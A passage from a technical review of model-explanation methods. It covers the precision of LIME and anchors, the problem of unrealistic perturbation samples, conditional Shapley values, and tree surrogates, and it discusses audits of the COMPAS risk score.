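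The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" covers two of the eight versions of the film review, or 25%. Both are positive, so the rule has a precision of 100%. The rule "contains 'not'" covers half of the versions but has a precision of only 50%.

Precision is the rule's fidelity on the inputs it covers, and coverage is what TREPAN calls reach. The test for an anchor is the same as TREPAN's test for a finished leaf, with the same settings of 95% and 5%. An anchor is much like a single finished branch of a TREPAN tree, grown to fit one input. Ribeiro and colleagues cite Craven and Shavlik in this paper too, but only as an example of a global surrogate that may mislead users.

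Ribeiro and colleagues also returned to Craven's practice of using real test cases. They produced explanations for one set of people or loans and measured precision and coverage on another. The table gives the results for a neural network. The first simulated user of LIME applies each explanation to every case, while the second applies it only when the surrogate is confident enough to match the anchors' precision.

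| Prediction | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied everywhere | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest after prison | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Bad loan | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors' precision on real cases was close to the promised 95%. The comparison with the first LIME user is harsh, since LIME's explanations were not designed to apply everywhere. At equal precision, neither method had consistently higher coverage, but a real LIME user would not know what level of confidence to require. Both methods had low coverage, about one case in a hundred for rearrest predictions.

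In one study, 26 students saw one explanation and then predicted the target's answers for new cases, or chose "I don't know". Two tasks used the income and rearrest data, and two used a network that answers questions about a picture.

| Task | Precision with LIME | Precision with an anchor | Cases attempted with LIME | Cases attempted with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
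| Rearrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

With anchors, people attempted about half as many cases but were rarely wrong. On the income task, multiplying the share of cases attempted by precision suggests that LIME's users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while users of anchors predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. After a second explanation, LIME's users were slightly more precise on this task than users of anchors (89.9% against 87.4%).

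Anchors work badly near the boundary between two classes, where almost any change to the input alters the prediction. When the model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation, so it applies to few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, although users may still apply it too widely.

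## What happens when LIME's samples do not resemble real data

Some of the altered inputs that LIME creates are off-distribution, meaning unlike any that the real data would produce, so the target model's training gives no reason to expect sensible outputs for them.

### How LIME makes its samples

Deleting words or graying out image patches often produces inputs that do not resemble real data. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad".

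*Explaining the Explainer* describes the different procedure that LIME uses for tables. LIME divides the range of each numerical feature into four intervals with equal numbers of training examples. For every sample, it picks one interval at random for each feature, independently of the other features, and draws a value inside it from a bell curve fitted to the training data. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature is in the same interval as in the original.

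Sampling each feature separately produces unrealistic samples when features depend on one another, as it did for TREPAN. *Extending LIME for Business Process Automation* (2021) simulates loan applicants whose credit and risk scores have a correlation of −0.9, so a high score on one almost always comes with a low score on the other. If each score is divided into quarters, LIME would put both scores in the top quarter or both in the bottom quarter in an eighth of its samples (two of the sixteen combinations), although fewer than one in a thousand simulated applicants have such scores.

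### Four models that agree on every applicant

In an invented example, a bank describes loan applicants by two yes/no features, "has a job" and "receives a salary". Half of the applicants have both and half have neither. Four models predict a 90% chance of repayment for applicants with both and 30% for applicants with neither. The models differ only on the two combinations that never occur.

LIME explains the prediction for an applicant with both features. It draws the features separately, so half of its samples are impossible applicants. At the default kernel width for two features, a sample has a weight of 1 if nothing has changed, 0.64 if one feature has changed and 0.41 if both have. Samples with a salary then carry 61% of the total weight, and the surrogate's weight for "has a job" is

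0.61 × (f(both) − f(salary only)) + 0.39 × (f(job only) − f(neither))

The weight for "receives a salary" follows in the same way.

| Model | Prediction, job only | Prediction, salary only | LIME's weight for job | LIME's weight for salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.76 |

The bank could never distinguish these models by their predictions for real applicants, yet LIME's explanations range from "only the job matters" to "the job counts against you". Checking the surrogate's fidelity would not reveal the problem, because every surrogate in the table is within 0.04 of its target on all four combinations.

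### Comparing the samples with real neighbours

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, compared LIME's samples with real data, using the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism from the original LIME paper. For each of 717 test posts, they used a statistical test to check whether LIME's samples and an equal number of similar training posts came from the same distribution. With 20 samples, the test found a difference for all 717 posts. The target's predictions on the two sets also differed for 515 posts with 20 samples and for all 717 with 200.

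The result is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, because all of LIME's samples for a post are fragments of that post, and a test with enough data was bound to distinguish them from other people's posts. Rahnama and Boström found the same for 188 photographs, but there they compared the samples with random images of the predicted class, which need not look much like the original. Their more relevant finding is that fidelity was lower when the difference was larger, though only in some cases.

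### Global features in local explanations

The samples can also be too far from the input to show how the target behaves near it. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) point out that LIME draws its samples for tables from the whole range of the data, wherever the input lies, and relies on the kernel to make the explanation local. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and used LIME to explain predictions in different places. The forest's boundary between the classes curves, but LIME's straight-line approximations had similar slopes everywhere.

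Their alternative, LocalSurrogate, searches outwards from the input for the nearest point that the target puts in another class, then samples evenly around that point. They measured local fidelity on new points drawn evenly from a small sphere around the input. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 1 means the surrogate ranks the two classes perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

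| Data | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel solved most of the problem on the half-moons but did little elsewhere. LocalSurrogate needs extra queries to find the boundary, and its samples still do not reflect dependencies between features. The test points do not reflect them either, so these scores do not show which surrogate would best match the target on real borrowers or patients.

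In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between the inputs it explains. To test the first two, they made artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions using three of the features, and each region had its own rule, based on three features, for assigning the class. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

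Different runs of LIME sometimes selected different features, although Ribeiro and colleagues had called it "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples less weight. In three regions, LIME also mostly picked the features that separate the regions, missing those that determine the class inside them. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sampling distribution to a tenth of its width for a point in one of these regions, LIME found the three locally relevant features.

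They illustrate the third source with two documents given to a classifier that separates posts on electronics from posts on cryptography. For one document, LIME chose the same relevant words, including "crypto", in every run, but for the other it chose mostly uninformative words. This difference may not be uncertainty in LIME. A classifier can use good evidence on one document and poor evidence on another, and a faithful explanation should show that.

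### A feature that vanishes at one kernel width

Even with a linear target and independent features, where unrealistic combinations cannot distort anything, LIME's weights can mislead. *Explaining the Explainer* derives the weights for this case, assuming unlimited samples and a kernel of exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is the distance between feature values and ν is the kernel width. If the target multiplies feature j by aⱼ, the formula amounts to

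weight of j = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the input's quarter − average of xⱼ outside it)

with both averages weighted by the kernel. For the target 10x₁ − 10x₂, the weights at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a kernel width of 1. The two features matter equally to the target, but the second looks much less important. At a width of 0.53, its weight was zero.

For example, suppose that a feature has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 10, and that its value in the input is 0.5. The quarter containing this value then runs from 0 to 0.67.

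| Kernel width | Centre of the weighted samples | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

At a kernel width of 0.69, the weighted samples centre on the middle of the quarter, so the feature's average is the same inside and outside the quarter. With a narrower kernel, the centre moves towards the input and the feature's weight becomes negative, even though raising the feature always raises the target's output.

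LIME's software avoids this failure by default. It measures distance by how many features have moved to a different quartile, so the two averages no longer depend on the kernel width. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default version and confirmed that it ignores features that a linear target does not use. For targets that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do, they found artifacts that can make the explanation misleading.

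### Shuffling one feature at a time

Like LIME's sampling of tabular data, permutation importance can test a model on examples that do not resemble real data. The method, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests it on pregnant men.

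One simulation study used an outcome that depends on ten features with known coefficients. The first five all had a coefficient of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. In 50 simulations with 2,000 examples each, random forests and neural networks made the two correlated features look more important than the other three with the same coefficient, and often more important than a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models ranked the features in the right order.

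A simpler simulation explains the error. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was closely correlated with it. The random forest had learned to ignore x₂ where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, some trees based their predictions on examples with a similar x₁ and others on examples with a similar x₂. Shuffling x₂ moved many examples into these corners and changed their predictions, so an irrelevant feature appeared to matter.

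One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among examples that are similar in other respects, which requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Another is to train a new model without the feature, or with its values shuffled, and see how much worse it does. This requires training an additional model for every feature. It also makes two correlated features look less important than their coefficients suggest, since each can partly replace the other. The published version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), refers to the need for extra models in its subtitle, "there is no free variable importance".

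When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from real data, temperature looked important after ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. But the size of the error seems to depend on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated Hooker and Mentch's type of simulation and found inflated importance for random forests, while the neural networks' results stayed close to those for independent features.

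For tabular data, LIME's default procedure samples across the whole range of the data. Hooker and Mentch say that LIME does not suffer from extrapolation because it uses the model's behaviour close to real inputs, but that would be true of a version that sampled only near those inputs, not of the default.

### More realistic samples for LIME

The loan paper, *Extending LIME for Business Process Automation*, proposes letting experts replace LIME's sampling with their own rules. Craven had earlier proposed building this kind of expert knowledge into TREPAN's instance model. The main drawback is the time it takes experts to write the rules, and the samples can still violate dependencies the experts don't know about.

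In *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation*, Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020) first build a graph of an image's patches, then sample linked patches together. This changes which patches disappear together but does not make an image with missing patches realistic.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) instead scores each sample for realism and multiplies the target's probability by the score. This seems a mistake, because it changes the output the surrogate is meant to imitate. If the target gives an odd sample a probability of 0.9 and the sample scores 0.2, the surrogate is trained on 0.18, as if the target had given the class a low probability. Giving the sample less weight in the regression would avoid this. Both methods need a reliable detector of unrealistic inputs.

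Rahnama and Boström suggest using real training examples near the input. These are realistic by definition, but the user needs access to the training data and enough close neighbours to fit a surrogate.

Stability checks address only random variation. A user can repeat LIME, as Zhang and colleagues did, and trust only the features that keep appearing. For the image network that took ten minutes per explanation in 2016, 100 runs would have taken almost 17 hours. Using more samples per run also helps. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of samples is enough for stable weights, but that number grows at least sixteenfold with each added component. Fewer samples may be enough in practice. An explanation can also be stable and wrong, as with model D, for which LIME would return almost the same weights every time.

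### Shapley values restricted to realistic data

Kernel SHAP also creates impossible applicants, because for tables it replaces an absent feature with values from randomly chosen training examples, whatever the other features are. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong even for a linear model. They instead draw the absent features from their conditional distribution given the present ones. In the bank's data, an applicant with a job would then always have a salary.

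The table shows both kinds of Shapley value for the applicant with a job and a salary. Each pair adds up to 0.30, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average of 0.60.

| Model | Job, drawn separately | Salary, drawn separately | Job, conditional | Salary, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
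| D | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The conditional values depend only on predictions for real applicants, so they are the same for all four models. They no longer reflect model D's strange predictions for impossible applicants, but they also assign credit to salary in model A, which does not use it.

Conditional distributions are rarely known, and each subset of features has its own, so ten features require about a thousand and twenty require about a million. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes training a second model, either to fill in missing features realistically or to predict the target model's average output from any subset of features. In both cases, the second model's errors affect the explanation. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), a model that fills in features may not keep the known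 features at their given values. The same paper warns that developers can build models that make such explainers produce misleading explanations, including explainers that use conditional distributions.

### Explaining the model or the data

Unrealistic inputs can be useful for telling models apart. Models A and B, for example, give different outputs only for impossible applicants. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature has to change that feature while holding the others fixed, even if nobody in the data has the resulting combination.

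Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right sampling method depends on the question. They call separate sampling "true to the model" and conditional sampling "true to the data", and consider the first best for most explanations. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years using four features, none of which was body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use. That credit misdescribes the model's calculation, but it could alert someone to a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

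Chen and colleagues also tested both choices on tasks where each should do well. In the first task, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them one by one to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from separate sampling. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's Shapley value under separate sampling is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the score changes when the feature is set to the average. Real applicants may also be unable to change one feature without changing others.

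The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over the group. But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit with separate sampling when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. So a biologist may do better by choosing a suitable model than by changing the explainer.

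Unrealistic inputs are easiest to justify for finding out whether a model uses a feature at all. They are harder to justify for measuring the size and sign of a feature's effect, which in model D come from predictions for inputs on which nobody trained or checked the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that explanations can be highly misleading when a model departs from the truth outside the data. If a bank told an applicant that having a job had counted against them, it would be describing model D's formula correctly, but the applicant would learn nothing useful about how the bank treats real people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between realistic and unrealistic inputs "a source of controversy".

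### Fluent samples and language models

Language models can now write the altered samples. For each sample, Mihaila and colleagues' LIME-LLM keeps some words and has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. Half of the fillings are meant to preserve the target's answer, and half to push it towards another class. An earlier method, LLiMe, has a language model paraphrase the text freely, which changes many words at once and makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

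Mihaila and colleagues explained the predictions of classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model, for 150 short texts. The texts were split equally among three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and spotting ungrammatical sentences. The table gives AUCs, which measure how well each method's ranking of words matched the words people marked as important.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
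|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues present these scores as evidence of fidelity, but the scores measure agreement with people. A classifier can reach the right answer for reasons that no person would give, and a faithful explanation would then score badly. LIME's lowest scores are also below the 0.5 or so expected if broken sentences gave it no useful information. Reversing its rankings would give 0.664 on hate speech and 0.745 on grammar, higher than any method in the table. LIME's weights must therefore contain information about these words, so a lack of information does not explain the low scores.

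LIME-LLM used only 20 samples per text, all from one request to a language model, but this still costs more than deleting words. The results also depend on which language model writes the samples. On film reviews, the score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

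Large language models are harder to explain because they can answer from memory. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on masking words are unreliable for them. If the answer stays the same after someone masks a supposedly important word, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may have answered from memory. Unnatural text can also trigger behaviour such as a refusal, which is weak evidence of how the model handled the original request.

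Researchers still use deletion, partly because it takes little computation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared the words behind language models' answers with those behind their explanations of those answers. Its LIME-based version could process tens of thousands of cases, whereas earlier work with SHAP had handled about 100. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated LIME and other methods on six models and seven prompts. It notes that deleting tokens can shift the input distribution, and that many programs substitute a standard token instead. Substitution preserves the text's length, but the result may be just as unnatural.

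### Citations of Craven's work on queries

Of the studies of LIME's samples described here, only the one by Laugel and colleagues cites Craven and Shavlik on queries. They cite the TREPAN paper to justify making new samples, because it showed that more examples in a region can improve a surrogate. They do not mention Craven's thesis, in which he found that trees copied the telephone ensembles better without artificial examples.

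Rahnama and Boström trace local surrogates back to ANN-DT, a 1999 method for extracting decision trees from neural networks, but do not cite Craven. Zhang and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch, Mihaila and colleagues, and *Explaining the Explainer* do not cite Craven either.

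## Surrogates of a whole model since 2015, and the dispute over COMPAS

The students in the distillation papers of 2014 and 2015 were neural networks, which were no easier to interpret than their teachers. Several groups then used the same training method with students built from decision trees, so that people could inspect the result. TREPAN had taken a similar approach twenty years earlier.

### Boosted trees for intensive care

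In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), Che, Purushotham and colleagues wanted doctors to be able to examine the reasons behind a network's predictions. They used data on 398 patients with respiratory failure at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Each patient had 109 values, mostly daily measurements from the first four days on a ventilator. One task was to predict which patients would die within 60 days, and 80 of them did.

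The surrogate was an ensemble of up to 100 gradient boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree had at most eight leaves. Che and colleagues trained the ensemble on the network's probabilities for the original patients, without generating artificial ones. In a variant that required access to the network's internals, the probabilities came from a logistic regression on the activity of its last hidden layer.

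The table gives AUCs for predicting death, where 0.5 would be no better than chance.

| Target network | Network | Boosted trees trained on it | Single tree trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.668 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| LSTM (reads the days in order) | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.712 |

Boosted trees trained directly on the true outcomes reached 0.723, and a single tree only 0.597, so the single tree gained a lot from the networks. Since the networks labeled no extra patients, the gain must have come from their probabilities rather than from thousands of additional labels, as it had for TREPAN's trees.

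The differences between the networks and their boosted trees are small compared with the variation between test rounds (a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08). Che and colleagues write that the surrogates always improved on the feedforward network and the autoencoder, but on their second task, which concerned time on the ventilator, the autoencoder scored slightly higher than its surrogate (0.721 against 0.719). The LSTM also scored well above its surrogate on that task (0.772 against 0.736).

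Che and colleagues report no fidelity, so a doctor cannot tell how often the trees and the network would disagree about a patient. Their surrogate is also an ensemble of the kind that Breiman and Shang, and Domingos, tried to make readable in the 1990s. They showed doctors only the most important tree from each ensemble and lists of the most important features. They cite Ba and Caruana, Hinton and colleagues, and the 2006 paper on compression, but not TREPAN.

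### A tree that makes soft decisions

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a single tree, but an unusual one. Each internal node i looks at the whole input x and sends it to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where σ is the logistic function, wᵢ a list of weights called a filter, bᵢ a bias, and β a number that makes the decisions sharper. If the top node sends an image right with probability 0.8, and the next node sends it right with probability 0.9, the image reaches that leaf with probability 0.72. Every leaf holds one fixed set of class probabilities. The tree's answer comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

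Because every decision is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, whereas TREPAN adds one test at a time. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities T and each leaf's probabilities Q, weighted by the probability P of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σ P(leaf) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₖ(leaf)

(The paper's formula takes a further logarithm, which must be a mistake because the quantity inside it is never positive.) A penalty encourages each node to use both of its branches. Without it, some nodes sent nearly all inputs down one branch and stopped learning.

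For handwritten digits, the training targets combined the true labels with a network's soft targets. Frosst and Hinton also suggest using the network to label unlabeled or artificial examples, so that the tree's lower nodes receive enough data. Craven and Shavlik had used TREPAN's query instances for the same purpose.

| Data | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with a network | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
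| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The tree recovered 49% of the gap in accuracy on digits but only 17% on letters, where the target was an ensemble. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity either, but the accuracies imply that it lies between 96.0% and 97.6% on digits and between 76.9% and 85.1% on letters. The tree therefore classified at least one letter in seven differently from the ensemble.

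This matters less because Frosst and Hinton propose to use the tree in place of the network, so an explanation read from the tree describes the model that made the decision. A full explanation is still long. With eight levels of decisions, the digit tree has 255 filters of 784 weights each, or about 200,000 numbers, though any one answer depends on only eight filters, which people can view as pictures. The Connect Four tree was more informative. Its top filter separated games played near the edges of the board from those played in the centre.

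Frosst and Hinton call their approach novel. They cite the 2006 work on compression and the LIME paper, but not TREPAN or born again trees.

### Extracting a tree by active sampling

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) introduced the surrogate closest to TREPAN in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. The surrogate is an ordinary decision tree with one feature per test, and the algorithm that builds it uses the target model to label new inputs at every split.

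1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs. Each component treats the features as independent, but the components have different averages.
2. For each leaf, draw new inputs from the mixture that satisfy all the tests on the path to it.
3. Label them with the target and find the test that best separates the classes.
4. Split the leaf where this test brings the largest gain, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit.

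Suppose, with invented figures, that a mixture has two equally common components with average ages of 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. If a path requires an age above 50, 16% of the younger component and 84% of the older one qualify. The algorithm therefore draws 84% of its inputs from the older component, and those inputs have that component's typical cholesterol and blood pressure. TREPAN's instance model could reflect this link between age and the other features only by re-estimating its distributions from the few training examples at a node. Bastani and colleagues could also sample exactly from the fitted mixture because their tests each used a single feature, which TREPAN's m-of-n tests did not allow.

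They prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree converges to the tree the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. This guarantees stability but not fidelity, since even the ideal tree of a given size may match its target poorly. Convergence was also slow in practice. With 20,000 samples, two runs on the same target agreed on only 67% of their nodes, still more than the 25% for born again trees.

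For classification, Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the tree finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, treating the target model's predictions as the truth. They compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree-learning program. *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter workshop paper by the same three researchers, explains that CART learned only from the target's predictions for the original training examples.

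| Data | Target | Target's F1 on true classes | Fidelity with new samples | Fidelity of CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | Random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Skin disease | Neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
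| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The comparison repeats Craven's test of TREPAN with and without query instances. New samples helped in all six cases here, and in six others that involved predicting numbers or controlling simulated machines. The largest gain was on the prostate cancer data, which covered only 97 patients. This fits Craven's finding that small data sets benefited. None of the twelve cases resembles his telephone data, where artificial examples made the trees worse.

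Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students questions about a tree and a list of rules, both extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes. On a question that required following nested conditions, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rules. The researchers could check four of the questions against the forest itself. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rules' answers matched on three.

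The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 on real patients, and the tree helped to show one reason. Among people over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest rated those with an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. If so, acting on the forest's prediction would have withdrawn help from these patients because they had already received some.

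The workshop paper says earlier extraction methods were designed for specific families of models, whereas its own works with any target model. This overlooks TREPAN, which Craven had applied unchanged to single networks and to ensembles. The longer paper compares its trees with Breiman and Shang's, but neither version cites TREPAN or compares its method with it.

### COMPAS and ProPublica

The researchers could query these target models, but someone who wants to check a company's secret model may have only a list of people and their scores. The best-known example is COMPAS, which rates a person's risk of committing another crime on a scale of 1 to 10. American courts use it in decisions about bail and parole. Its maker, Northpointe (now called Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret.

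In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* adjusted for earlier crimes, later crimes, age and gender, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77% more likely to get one for violent reoffending. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and ProPublica defended it in a technical response.

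The figures come from a logistic regression that predicts COMPAS's scores from race and the other factors. The regression is therefore a global surrogate, although ProPublica did not call it one.

### Two transparent models side by side

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues audited COMPAS on the same data with two models instead of one. They trained a mimic model to predict each person's COMPAS score and an outcome model to predict, for the same people and from the same features, whether they reoffended. Where the two models differ on a feature, COMPAS may be treating it in a way the outcomes do not justify.

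Such a comparison needs models whose parts line up, and two decision trees rarely do. Tan and colleagues used an additive model, which gives each feature, and optionally each pair of features, its own contribution:

prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ can be plotted as a curve, such as risk against age. Subtracting one model's curve from the other's shows where the models disagree and by how much. The researchers retrained both models on many subsets of the data to estimate margins of error for the differences.

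They first tried the method on scores whose inputs were known. One published score predicts whether someone stopped by New York police carries a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Trained on 126,457 records with 40 features, the mimic model recovered these three numbers and gave every other feature zero. The Chicago police scored people for their risk of being involved in a shooting. The police published 16 features of these people and said that the score used only eight. The mimic model gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex, although some of them were useful to the outcome model.

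For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on the number of earlier offences and on ages from 20 to 70. They differed in other respects:

- COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was among the highest.
- It rated African American defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified.
- It rated women as riskier, and men as less risky, than the outcomes justified.

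Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, and that some groups were small. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20.

They also measured how well the mimic models matched the scores, using root-mean-square error because the scores are numbers. These are the results for additive models with pairs of features.

| Score | Range | Error | Error as share of range |
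|---|---|---|---|
| New York weapon score | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 16.5 | 3% |
| Lending Club loan ratings | 2–36 | 2.52 | 7% |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.00 | 22% |

An error of 2 points on a ten-point scale is large. If all ten scores were equally common, a program that always predicted the average would have an error of 2.87, so the mimic model accounts for only about half of the variation in COMPAS scores. A random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a lack of data was not the main problem.

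A likelier cause is that COMPAS uses information missing from ProPublica's data. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the mimic model and the outcome model made their larger errors on the same people, as they would if a missing feature affected both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The COMPAS correlation is weak but consistent with the mimic model's poor fidelity.

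The paper cites Ba and Caruana, Hinton and colleagues, and the 2006 work on distillation but, again, does not cite TREPAN. Unlike TREPAN, its method does not query the model, so it cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together in the data.

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) put another step between COMPAS and the explanation. It trained boosted trees to predict which people COMPAS rated as low risk, with an AUC of 0.83, and then explained those trees with Shapley values. Whatever these values show about race applies to COMPAS only as far as the trees match it.

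### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates should not serve as explanations when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. Her case against them has three premises:

- An explanation that was completely faithful to the original model would equal it, so nobody would need the original.
- Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, so people cannot trust it, or the model it explains.
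- Even an explanation that almost always gives the model's answers may get them from different features.

Rudin concludes that people should use readable models from the start. She calls it a myth that such models are less accurate when the data has meaningful features. For example, her group's program CORELS found a list of three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

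Tan and colleagues' outcome models support her claim. A linear model and a random forest both predicted who would reoffend with an AUC of 0.73, and the additive model with pairs of features had an AUC of 0.75. But Frosst and Hinton's tree was 15 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble at recognizing letters, so the claim does not hold for every kind of readable model and every task.

### A perfect match

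The premise that a perfect explanation makes the original unnecessary is correct in that an exact copy can replace the original. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) aims for trees that are equivalent to a network controlling a machine, and such a tree could run the machine itself. But the premise also depends on the explanation being readable. Domingos's exact copy of 25 trees would have had 10²⁵ leaves, too many to explain anything.

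It also leaves out the difference between a model that is too complicated to understand and one that is secret. Rudin makes this distinction herself, and thinks COMPAS is the secret kind, since its documentation suggests a formula that people could read. If an auditor reconstructed that formula perfectly, a court could stop paying for COMPAS. Until it did, defendants would still receive COMPAS scores, and the reconstruction would be their best account of how those scores were calculated.

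### Wrong one time in ten

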